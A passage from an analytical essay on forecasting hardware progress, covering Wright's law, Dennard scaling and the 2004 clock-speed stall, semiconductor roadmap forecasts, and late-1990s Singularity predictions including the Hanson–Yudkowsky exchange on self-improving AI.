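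But guessing at a limit can do more harm than leaving it out. Way and colleagues examined energy models that set "floor costs", levels below which the price of solar power could never fall. Actual prices repeatedly fell below them. Across 2,905 projections from such models, the average predicted fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. The modellers had also capped how fast solar power could spread, so the floors explain only part of the error. A forecast should include a limit when someone can say what causes it and at what cost or size it takes effect.

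### Wright's law

The time trend treats progress as something that comes with the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying aircraft, proposed that costs depend on how much an industry has made. Wright's law holds that the unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

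y = y(0) + ωx

where ω is negative when costs fall. A common explanation is that workers and engineers learn by doing, with cumulative production as a rough measure of their experience.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω for the transistor at −0.849, which means each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 44%. The logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582 a year, a doubling roughly every 14 months. Multiplying that rate by ω gives a yearly change of −0.494 in the logarithm of cost, almost exactly the drift in the time trend.

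Wright's law matches the time trend because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, cost must follow Wright's law if production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, whichever of the two drives the other. Nagy and colleagues found both exponential trends in most of their 62 technologies. They tested six proposed laws and ranked Wright's first, with the time trend close behind. The most elaborate law, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

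Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a version of Wright's law in which shocks accumulate. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, but it did only slightly better than the time trend. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, because cumulative production smooths out good and bad years, so its logarithm rises almost linearly with time.

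Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative transistor production had grown half as fast for ten years. Under Wright's law, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 12, compared with about 140 at the old growth rate. The time trend would still have given a factor of 148. A forecaster who expects sales to boom or level off can use Wright's law to include that expectation, but then also needs a production forecast, which has its own error range.

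This use of Wright's law assumes that production causes costs to fall, which the data do not establish. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs could be causing production to rise. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially. That favours the time trend, though patents are an indirect measure of experience. Forecasters must also decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable choices about how learning spreads between regions, designs and components gave materially different forecasts even at the same learning rate. For chips, forecasters could count all transistors ever made or only those from the current process node.

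When production is growing at its usual rate, the time trend is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate. Wright's law is worth the extra work when there is a specific reason to expect production growth to change.

### Trends compared with expert forecasts

If the trend is only a default, people who know a technology well should be able to improve on it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* by comparing two kinds of forecast for each of six energy technologies. One kind came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs. The other came from four statistical methods based on either Wright's law or the time trend, using only data available up to some past year. The team checked every forecast against actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts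 looked ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research institute linked to one of the researchers.

The statistical methods did better. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts were also too confident, and when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. The team thinks this was probably because government policies, markets and social pressure had changed the energy sector in ways that past data did not capture.

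The sample is small, covering six related technologies over a decade of unusual policy support, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Other evidence from energy also suggests that models do better. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that put the price of battery packs in 2050 at about $100 per kilowatt-hour, a level the market reached in 2024. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

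These results are evidence against asking specialists what a technology will cost and when. They are much weaker evidence about engineering forecasts, because a specialist can name a future cost without identifying the device, factory and manufacturing steps that would achieve it. Many of the surveyed technologies also depended on subsidies and on how quickly people installed them, and engineers have no special knowledge of either.

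Specialists do better when questions stay close to what they know. In the 2024 study *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each project had to customise them. The researchers then matched the answers to the improvement rates of existing technologies with similar features. They checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, and the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%.

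## Checking whether the causes of the trend still hold

An error range built from past data can't show that a particular trend is about to end. To anticipate that, a forecaster has to find out what has been driving the trend and whether it can continue. The best test case is processor clock speed, which rose for more than thirty years and then nearly stopped rising around 2004, although transistor counts kept growing.

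A processor's clock is a signal that times its circuits, which complete one small stage of work on each tick. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971. In November 2004 the company's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (GHz, or billions of ticks per second), about 5,100 times as fast, which works out to growth of 30% a year. Intel had cancelled the chip's planned successor earlier that year because it would have used too much power. In late 2022 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 5.8 GHz for short periods, so growth over those 18 years averaged only 2.4% a year.

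### Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling was the physical cause of the earlier growth. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks together. They studied the type that nearly all chips now use, in which a voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current on and off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. The benefits of this scaling depend on reducing all the voltages along with the dimensions, according to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012).

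One process node shrinks lengths by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two). The other changes follow from that.

| Quantity | Proportional to | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage, V | | ÷ 1.4 |
| Area of a transistor | length × width | ÷ 2 |
| Capacitance, C (charge held per volt) | area ÷ insulator thickness | ÷ 1.4 |
| Current, I | V² ÷ insulator thickness | ÷ 1.4 |
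| Switching time | C × V ÷ I | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock speed, f | 1 ÷ switching time | × 1.4 |

A transistor uses energy proportional to C × V² each time it switches, so its power is proportional to C × V² × f. After one shrink, this becomes

(1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4 = 1/1.4², or about one half

With each generation, twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each used half the power, so the power per unit area stayed constant. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes the same balance, in which the energy saved on each switch exactly offsets the increase in the number of switches and their speed. Every generation therefore brought a 40% faster clock and twice the transistors with no more heat to remove.

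Manufacturers never followed the rule exactly, but they did lower the voltage from 5 volts to 1 volt. Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calculated that this drop alone had cut power 25-fold, because power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

### What happens when voltage stops falling

Now suppose that transistors keep shrinking and clocks keep speeding up by 1.4 times per generation, but the voltage stays fixed. The power of each transistor becomes

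(1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1

Each transistor uses as much power as before and the same area holds twice as many, so power per unit area doubles with each generation. After three generations, it would be eight times as high.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | × 1 | ÷ 1.4 |
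| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Even at a constant clock speed, power per unit area rises by 40% a generation (last column). Designers responded by putting several slower processor cores on a chip and leaving parts of it idle at any moment.

*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that Moore's Law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would have melted. That is right for chips whose transistors are all in use at once. But transistor counts kept growing for many years after Dennard scaling ended and clock speeds stalled, because a chip can hold more transistors than it can run at full speed at the same time.

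### Why voltage could not keep falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold some current still leaks through. Gonzalez et al. (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, express this leakage in terms of the threshold voltage and a quantity called the subthreshold slope. In powers of ten,

leakage = I₀ × 10^(−V_T/S)

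where I₀ is the leakage at a threshold of zero, V_T is the threshold voltage and S is the drop in threshold that multiplies leakage by ten. In the chips of that period, S was about 0.1 volts. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.25 volts, which takes about three generations of Dennard scaling, therefore multiplies leakage by 10^4.5, or roughly 30,000. For decades this hardly mattered because thresholds were high and leakage started from almost nothing. By about 2004 it had become a substantial part of a chip's power. Leakage also continues throughout every clock cycle, whereas a transistor uses switching energy only at the moment it switches.

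With the threshold voltage held steady, designers could not keep lowering the supply voltage either. The current through a switched-on transistor depends on the gap between the two, so narrowing the gap makes the transistor slower.

The limit comes from temperature. Electrons in warm silicon have a range of energies, and the most energetic ones cross the barrier meant to stop them. Shrinking the transistor does not narrow that range, so at room temperature S cannot fall below about 0.06 volts in a transistor of this type.

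According to Keast's slides, the industry projected in 2006 that supply voltage would fall only from 1.0 to 0.5 volts over the next 15 years. With a new node every three years, Dennard scaling would have required a drop to about 0.18 volts in that time.

### What the engineers had written

In the 1974 paper that introduced the scaling rules, Dennard and colleagues noted an exception. They wrote that the transistor's behaviour below the threshold voltage "does not scale as desired", and they were particularly concerned about memory chips, which need low leakage. In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and judged that leakage would remain fairly manageable until that year. They chose 2004 as the end of their guidelines, not as a prediction of when scaling would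 break down, but they had identified the right problem nine years ahead.

The industry also published a roadmap, a shared schedule of technical targets for coming chip generations. The first edition came out in the United States in 1992, and industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. For ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), 839 experts set out what chips would need over the next 15 years. The tables used colours to show how confident the contributors were:

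| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| White | Manufacturers have a solution and are optimising it |
| Yellow | Manufacturers know a solution, but it needs more development |
| Red | Nobody knows a manufacturable solution with reasonable confidence |

A later edition added a category for temporary workarounds that would let production start on time. White and yellow cells come close to describing a known route, but each covers only one parameter, such as insulator thickness, and a chip must meet all the parameters at once.

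Contributors called the red area the "Red Brick Wall", and the same colour covered two very different situations. In one, experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. In the other, they agreed that the industry would never reach the value, because progress would end or some workaround would make the number irrelevant.

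The 1999 edition of the ITRS warned that a wall of technical problems could block further scaling by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought the date forward to as early as 2003. Clock speeds stalled between those two dates. This was less of a success for engineering knowledge than it looks, because the industry solved many of the problems in the wall. One was another kind of leakage, through the gate's insulating layer, which by 2001 was less than two nanometres thick. The ITRS experts expected low-power chips to need a new insulating material by about 2005. Intel began selling processors with one in 2007, after a search that had started in the mid-1990s.

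The warnings of 2001 included both leakage through the insulator and leakage below the threshold voltage. Engineers already had candidate materials for a better insulator and needed to find one that worked in a factory. The obstacle to reducing leakage below the threshold was the energy of electrons at room temperature, which a better insulator could not change. A forecaster who asked only whether a solution was known would have treated the two problems alike.

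### The clock-speed forecasts

Despite the warnings, the roadmap's figures for clock speed kept rising. The table gives the forecasts in three editions, in GHz.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The older forecasts were more accurate. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reports that the 1999 roadmap forecast 3.5 GHz for 2004 and 4.15 GHz for 2005, close to the 3.8 GHz that Intel achieved. The targets became more ambitious just as the trend was breaking down. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) quotes Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the US industry on the roadmap committee, describing the 2005 proposal as "significantly more aggressive"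 on several measures.

The forecast rested on engineering reasoning. Up to 2000, the roadmap's model had clock speed doubling with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of 1.4, and designers supplied another 1.4 by dividing the work into shorter stages, so that less work had to be done in each clock cycle. From 2001 the contributors recognised that the second source was running out, because very short stages waste much of their time passing results along. The 2005 edition of the ITRS roadmap therefore fixed the length of a stage from 2007 onwards, so that clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed. The contributors expected switching time to fall by 14.7% a year, which gives clock speed growth of 17.2% a year (1 ÷ (1 − 0.147) ≈ 1.172).

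Before the 2007 edition of the ITRS roadmap, its designers had stopped counting on one cause of clock-speed growth that could not continue, but they still relied on another that depended on power. In the 2007 edition, they cut the growth rate to about 8%, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip below roughly 200 watts. That edition was the first to list a limit on total power among the reasons clock speeds could not keep growing at their old pace.

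Compounding shows how much the change of rate matters. From 4.7 GHz in 2007, 15 years of growth at 17.2% gives

4.7 × 1.172^15 = 51 GHz

in 2022, and 8% gives 15 GHz. (The 2007 table lists 14.3 GHz, because the rate behind it is slightly under 8%.) The next table compares these with the 5.8 GHz processor sold that year and with two other forecasts: the long-run trend, and the 2005 edition's own figures extended by two years.

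| Forecast for 2022 | Clock speed | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 1971–2004 continued at 30% a year | about 400 GHz | 70 |
| 2005 edition, extended at 17.2% a year | 100 GHz | 17 |
| 4.7 GHz in 2007, growing 17.2% a year | 51 GHz | 9 |
| 4.7 GHz in 2007, growing 8% a year | 15 GHz | 2.6 |

Even the 2005 roadmap was more accurate than extrapolation from the longest available record. The revised 2007 forecast was much more accurate still, but it came three years after the trend had broken. Assuming in 2005 that clock speeds would stay at 3.8 GHz would have been more accurate than all four forecasts.

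### Were they targets or predictions?

A defender of the roadmap can reply that these numbers were never predictions. The 2007 edition describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus. It says that red numbers are only warnings, and that treating every number as certain, whatever its colour, would be "a serious mistake".

The way the roadmap's contributors chose its numbers supports this. In a 2005 talk, Zeitzoff, who worked on its transistor chapter, said that the chapter's projections assumed the industry would meet key Moore's Law targets. Contributors to the 2001 edition described the headline tables as a "top-down business incentive", meant to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) likewise describes the transistor projections as driven by targets for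 performance and leakage.

The reply explains why the numbers were high, but it does not excuse all of them. The foreword to the 2001 edition says the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. In 2007 the contributors still thought it reasonable to base forecasts on targets with known solutions or acceptable workarounds. The 2005 edition also listed 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, when Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz, and a figure for the current year is hard to call an aspiration.

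The targets also failed to fit together. Both the 2001 and 2005 editions describe a processor for 2007 with a gate 25 nanometres long and a power limit of about 190 watts. In the 2001 edition this chip runs at 6.7 GHz on 0.7 volts. In the 2005 edition it runs at 9.3 GHz on 1.1 volts. Since power is proportional to C × V² × f, and transistors of the same size have about the same capacitance, the second version needs

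(1.1 ÷ 0.7)² × (9.3 ÷ 6.7) = 3.4 times

as much switching power as the first. The contributors had accepted that voltage would not fall as planned, raised the clock speed anyway and left the power limit where it was. Fewer transistors switching at once could have closed part of the gap, but a forecaster needed only two public documents to see that something had to give.

If the roadmap took its targets from Moore's Law, its agreement with the trend is not independent evidence for either. An engineering forecast has to start from the devices and manufacturing steps and work out what they can achieve. Much of the roadmap instead started from the desired result and listed what engineers would have to invent to reach it. The section on building forecasts from known stages discusses how the roadmap's modern successors compare.

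### Coordination around the expected pace

Working backwards still helped suppliers coordinate. A new chip generation needs printing machines, chemicals, masks and design software from many companies, all ready at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes early and may lose them to a competitor if it finishes late. With a common date, all the suppliers know when to be ready and have a reason to expect that the others will be.

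Moore's Law may have been self-fulfilling in this sense. The 2007 roadmap accepted that view "to a certain extent", because companies had measured themselves against the roadmap and it had helped to drive research. The same mechanism underlies Moore and Mead's belief that fear of falling behind kept the industry moving.

The break in the clock-speed trend shows the limits of expectations. The same companies followed the same roadmap for clock speed and transistor size and expected both to improve, but only transistor size did so at anything like the old rate. Coordination could bring money and suppliers together at the right time, but clock speed also depended on the energy of electrons at room temperature, which coordination could not lower.

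The industry also adjusted its expectations to match results. The 2001 edition defined Moore's Law as a doubling of components every 18 months, and the 2005 edition changed the period to 24 months. The industry would have had no reason to make this change if belief alone had set the pace. More plausibly, a shared schedule made progress steadier and perhaps faster, within the limits of physics and budgets.

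A trend that depends on coordination can weaken if companies leave the industry, stop sharing plans or no longer agree on the next step, so the structure of the industry is part of a forecaster's evidence. By the time the last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors appeared in 2016, very few manufacturers were still competing to make the most advanced chips, and a forecaster could learn more from their individual plans than from an industry-wide expectation.

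### Rising research effort

Steady progress can also hide a steep rise in the research needed to sustain it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of researchers behind Moore's Law by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of a chip in recent years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

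Transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year while the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

Transistor density has followed a roughly straight line over time on a logarithmic chart, but that steady growth depended on a research workforce that was itself growing exponentially. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the workforce of the early 1970s, faced with the problems of recent chips, would have doubled density every 36 years instead of every two. Holding the workforce constant would have had a milder effect, gradually lengthening the doubling time as the problems became harder.

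The exact factor is uncertain because company research budgets pay for designing new products as well as for shrinking transistors, and because it is debatable which companies to include. Part of the increase may also reflect a larger market, which makes it worthwhile to fund projects that companies would previously have ignored. But unless these objections account for nearly all of the 18-fold rise, the same progress now takes more research than it used to.

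Companies could afford rising equipment and factory costs because their market was growing. The 2007 edition of the ITRS put the historical growth of the chip market at about 17% a year and noted that it had since slowed. Cheaper components brought in new customers, whose spending funded research that made components cheaper still. In 2001 the roadmap acknowledged that most people in the industry found it hard to imagine affording another 15 years of such cost increases. Manufacturers kept paying for new nodes over those 15 years, though for most buyers the cost of a transistor had stopped falling by about 2012. An argument that the next node looks unaffordable is therefore weak evidence that nobody will build it, and somewhat better evidence that its benefits will cost more.

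### Checks for any hardware trend

The clock-speed case suggests several checks that a forecaster can make without inside information. The right-hand column gives what each check would have shown in 2005.

| Check | Result for clock speed in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Divide the trend into its causes and estimate how much each contributes | Faster transistors and shorter stages each gave a factor of 1.4 per generation |
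| Find any cause that can be used up | Stages were already close to their shortest practical length |
| List the other quantities that must keep changing | Voltage had to fall with size, but remained near 1.1 volts |
| Put all the forecast values into the same physical formula | Power would exceed the limit many times over |
| Compare successive industry plans | The voltage planned for 2007 had risen from 0.7 to 1.1 volts |
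| Ask whether spending and staff can keep growing | Costs were rising, but this was not the immediate limit |

The fourth check takes a few lines. Between 2005 and 2020, the 2005 edition of the ITRS has the spacing of a processor's wires shrinking by a factor of 6.4, so on Dennard's rules capacitance per unit area rises 6.4 times. Clock speed rises 14 times. Voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.7 volts, which reduces power by a factor of about 2.5. Power per unit area therefore grows by

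6.4 × 14 ÷ 2.5 = about 36 times

whereas the same edition allows an increase of only 1.2 times. The calculation assumes that the same share of transistors switches on every tick, and designers can reduce that share, but a gap of 30 times is too large to leave unexplained. The 2007 edition fails the same check by a factor of about six, a sign that even 8% a year was too optimistic.

The second check applies to more than clock speeds. Part of the recent improvement in AI chips came from using numbers with fewer bits, and a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 16 can halve the length only a few more times. A forecaster should extrapolate this gain separately from the rest of the trend and end the extrapolation where the gain runs out.

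It also helps to ask whether an improvement in a device applies to the whole product. The writer Damien Broderick (2002) quoted a June 2001 news report that Intel's new experimental transistors should lead to chips running at 20 GHz, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 1.7 GHz. A single transistor can switch very fast without overheating, but a chip with a billion transistors has to remove the heat from all of them at once.

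A failed check warns that a trend may end, but it does not show when, and many such warnings turn out to be false. The warning deserves more weight when the obstacle comes from something that shrinking transistors cannot change, when related measurements have already started to slip, and when nobody can name a device that avoids the problem. Subthreshold leakage met all three conditions by 2005, so a forecaster had good grounds to drop the old growth rate for clock speed at once. Gate-insulator leakage met only some of them, because researchers had been testing replacement materials for about a decade. In that case, a forecaster had good grounds to keep the trend for transistor size but allow for a delay of a few years.

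## Deciding when engineering knowledge should replace the trend

A forecaster who checks an old growth rate and finds it unsafe to extrapolate still needs a date. The forecaster can extend the trend, perhaps at a slower rate, or estimate the date from the devices, factories and schedules that would produce each stage. The default argument is a rule for choosing between these two methods.

### The default argument

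The argument has three premises:

1. Moore's Law summarises progress by routes that hardly anyone could describe more than a chip generation or two in advance.
2. Where the route to a stage is known, the date should come from the route. If a company has a working device and a factory due to start selling chips in 2033, the speed at which other engineers solved other problems in 1985 has no effect on that date.
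3. Beyond the last known route, the trend is a default. A forecaster uses it for lack of anything better and gives it a wide error range.

The main dispute is over whether the trend should still count for something once the route is known. Take again the chip that the trend puts in 2030 and the manufacturers' plans put in 2033. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is two years for the trend date and one year for the planned date. If the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate average gives the trend a weight of

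1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2

which moves the forecast about seven months earlier than the plan.

The errors are probably related, though, because anything that delays the factory makes both dates too early. If σ_p is the typical error of the plan, σ_t that of the trend and ρ the correlation between them, the trend's weight becomes

(σ_p² − ρσ_pσ_t) ÷ (σ_p² + σ_t² − 2ρσ_pσ_t)

With ρ at 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 0, so the trend gets no weight in the forecast. The default argument assumes a case like this one, in which anything that throws off the planned date throws off the trend date by the same amount, and the trend date has additional errors of its own. But if planners make mistakes that do not affect the trend date, such as habitually promising chips too early, the trend keeps some weight.

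### Moore's 1975 forecast

In 1975, Moore applied this reasoning to one part of a trend. The number of components per chip had doubled every year since 1959. He calculated how much of that growth came from larger chips and finer lines, then attributed the rest to "cleverness" in designing circuits and devices, such as leaving less empty space between components. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

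| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Growth | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 times | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Cleverer design | About 100 times | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| All together | About 65,000 times | 16 | 1 |

The figure for cleverness is whatever growth the other factors leave unexplained, so any error in the other figures changes it. The total of 65,000 is based on annual doubling, but the most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components. With that count, cleverness contributed a factor of about 50. Mollick (2006) instead divides the growth into four factors and separates technical innovation from cleverness.

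Moore then asked whether each source could continue. If the trend in chip size held, a chip would be 0.3 inches square by 1980 and would fit easily on the three-inch wafers already in use. Larger chips needed fewer defects per unit area, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to that. Experimental transistors suggested that lines could shrink from five micrometres to about one before any basic problem arose.

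Cleverness was different. The most complex chip on his graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes packets of charge between neighbouring electrodes. Its components needed no separate contacts and sat almost side by side, so he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the remaining sources had produced 20 × 32 = 640-fold growth in 16 years, or 9.3 doublings. The new doubling time was therefore

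16 ÷ 9.3 = 1.7 years, or about 21 months

Moore rounded this to two years. The unrounded figure matches the 21 months that he later gave as the actual pace since 1975.

Moore replaced the trend only where he knew why it would fail, and kept it for chip size and line width. When he reviewed the record in 1995, line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old curve, and chip size had grown slightly more slowly than before. In 1975 he had expected electron beams and X-rays to produce the finer lines, but manufacturers kept using light. A forecaster who dated the finer lines from progress in X-ray equipment would have done worse than one who extended the trend.

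### When inside knowledge made the forecast worse

Moore also used his knowledge of Intel's plans, and this part of the forecast was wrong. His calculation implied that growth would slow at once, but he allowed about five years for the change. Intel had a CCD memory with more than 128,000 components almost ready to announce and was working on another with four times the capacity. These products would have kept component counts doubling every year for most of that time.

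Neither became a commercial product, because alpha particles from the packaging materials could erase stored bits. Moore later said he had had "too much visibility into what I believed to be the near future". The table compares his published forecast, simplified to an abrupt slowdown in 1980, with the alternatives. All start from 32,000 components in 1975.

| Forecast | Components in 1980 | Components in 1995 |
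|---|---|---|
| Annual doubling continues | 1 million | 34 billion |
| Annual doubling until 1980, then every two years | 1 million | 190 million |
| Growth from larger chips and finer lines only | 250,000 | 105 million |

In 1995 the industry was about to introduce a 64-megabit memory chip with about 67 million transistors, or 134 million components counting capacitors. The calculation without the CCD products gives a number between those two figures. Continuing the annual trend gives one at least 250 times too high.

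The episode counts against a simple version of the default argument. Intel already sold a smaller CCD memory, knew how to make the next one and had a date for it, so the route was known. Moore was helped by knowing that one source of growth had nearly run out, which was true whichever products succeeded. His information about the CCD memories was more detailed, but it was useful only if those products reached the market. A forecast based on a known route therefore needs an estimate of the chance that the route fails.

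### Bostrom's fifteen-year limit

In 1997 Bostrom thought that Moore's Law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Computers might well go on doubling in speed every 12 or 18 months after that, but nobody could use Moore's Law as the reason to expect it.

For later dates, Bostrom would rely on studies of physical feasibility. These don't establish when a technology will arrive, so he accepted a wider error range in years. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, and listed ways around it that researchers were already developing. The outcomes in the right-hand column give a rough test of such a list.

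| Route proposed in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Masks that shift the phase of light, for lines of 0.13 micrometres | Manufacturers adopted them and went on to print much finer lines with light |
| Extreme ultraviolet light | Entered volume production around 2019 |
| X-rays | Never became a standard way of making chips |
| Writing circuits with electron beams | Remained too slow for mass production, but became the usual way to make masks |
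| Wafers 300 mm across | Became standard in the 2000s |
| Gallium arsenide in place of silicon | Found uses in radio and optical chips, but did not replace silicon in processors |

The list gave good reason to expect the industry to get past the limits it then faced, but it would have been a poor guide to when. In 1997, engineers were working on both extreme ultraviolet lithography and 300 mm wafers, yet extreme ultraviolet lithography reached volume production more than fifteen years after 300 mm wafers did.

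Bostrom did not derive his fifteen-year limit, and he exceeded it himself when he used the law to date hardware to 2015 and 2024. The evidence on forecast errors suggests no sharp limit. In Farmer and Lafond's 95% range for the cost of a transistor, the top is about 110 times the bottom after ten years and about 1,550 times after twenty. How far ahead to trust the trend therefore depends on how much precision the forecaster needs.

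In 1995 Moore limited his extrapolation by chip generation instead of by year. The price of a typical manufacturing machine had risen from about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon reach $12 million. He extended that curve only to the generation with lines 0.18 micrometres wide, because he had "no faith" in simple extrapolation beyond it. He saw no way for conventional optics to go further, though he admitted that people had said the same about one micrometre. This kind of limit moves forward as engineers learn more, whereas a fifteen-year limit stays the same however well the technology is understood.

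### Dating superintelligence in the late 1990s

Around the same time, some writers were using Moore's Law in forecasts of machines more intelligent than people, whose creation they called the Singularity. They mostly used the law to estimate when hardware would reach a given level of performance, but the important events in their forecasts depended on technologies with no measured trend.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) described an AI that could rewrite its own program and whose progress depended on its intelligence, efficiency and computing power. In the short term, its computing power would be fixed, or would rise over months only as Moore's Law delivered faster machines. The AI might therefore be stuck at about human ability for "two or three additional doublings of power", with ten years as his upper limit. Three doublings take four and a half years at 18 months each,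 so his limit allowed for a slower pace. Once the AI was intelligent enough to improve chips or invent new manufacturing methods, he expected computing power to rise sharply and the old rate to stop applying.

This argument has the same form as the default one, in which forecasters use the trend until a better account of the cause replaces it. Here, though, the replacement was speculative. Nobody had built a self-improving AI, so nobody could estimate how long its work on chips would take.

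Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, dated technologies in "Current Rate No Singularity" time, meaning the year each would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He used these dates to see which technologies were in a race. He gave nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom, a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and new investment, he moved the date for even odds to 2010 or earlier. He dated copying a human mind into a computer to 2040.

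Moore could count components, but nanotechnology had no similar record of steady progress towards a working machine, so there was no "current rate" to measure or extrapolate. Yudkowsky reached his range by interpolating experts' guesses and adjusting for recent news. Nobody had built such a machine by 2020, so the outcome fell outside his 95% confidence range.

The *Plan* treats Moore's Law as something that could fail for lack of customers. Each new chip factory cost more than the last, so the trend depended on growing demand, which makes it a poor candidate for a law of nature. Yudkowsky worried that people were beginning to wonder whether they needed the fastest machine, and he suggested encouraging software that would make good use of enormous computing power.

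In *Matrioshka Brains*, Robert Bradbury (1999) considered a much more distant stage, in which layers of computers around a star would use its entire energy output. He argued that progress in computing and nanotechnology made such machines feasible, and discussed obstacles such as waste heat and the supply of materials. A study like this can set a ceiling on the power available for computing. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 30 trillion times the power that humanity used in 1999, or 45 doublings. Moore's Law cannot predict when computers would reach that ceiling, even though 45 doublings at two years each add up to 90 years, because a record of components per chip does not show how quickly anyone could build collectors around the Sun.

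### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Critics directly challenged some of these claims in September 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the singularity, an idea that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularised. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed on an email list.

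During that discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted an argument from one of Yudkowsky's earlier essays. Computer speeds double every two years because researchers find ways to make them faster. Suppose that computers equivalent to people, expected around 2035, took over the research. They would need two years for the first doubling. Running on the faster machines, they would need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. The total is

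2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which the model gives infinite speed.

Hanson objected that the doubling time had never varied with the amount of thought available. The human population grew for centuries without any improvement in computers, and he doubted that putting many people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much. He also believed that the pace of improvement over the previous half century had not risen in proportion to the number of hardware researchers, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

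Bloom and colleagues published suitable figures 22 years later. Their estimate that research productivity in chips fell by nearly 7% a year means that each two-year doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. Hanson was therefore right that progress was not proportional to effort. In Yudkowsky's series, however, the correction is small. Each interval becomes 1.15 ÷ 2 = 0.575 times the last, instead of half, and the total is

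2 ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 4.7 years

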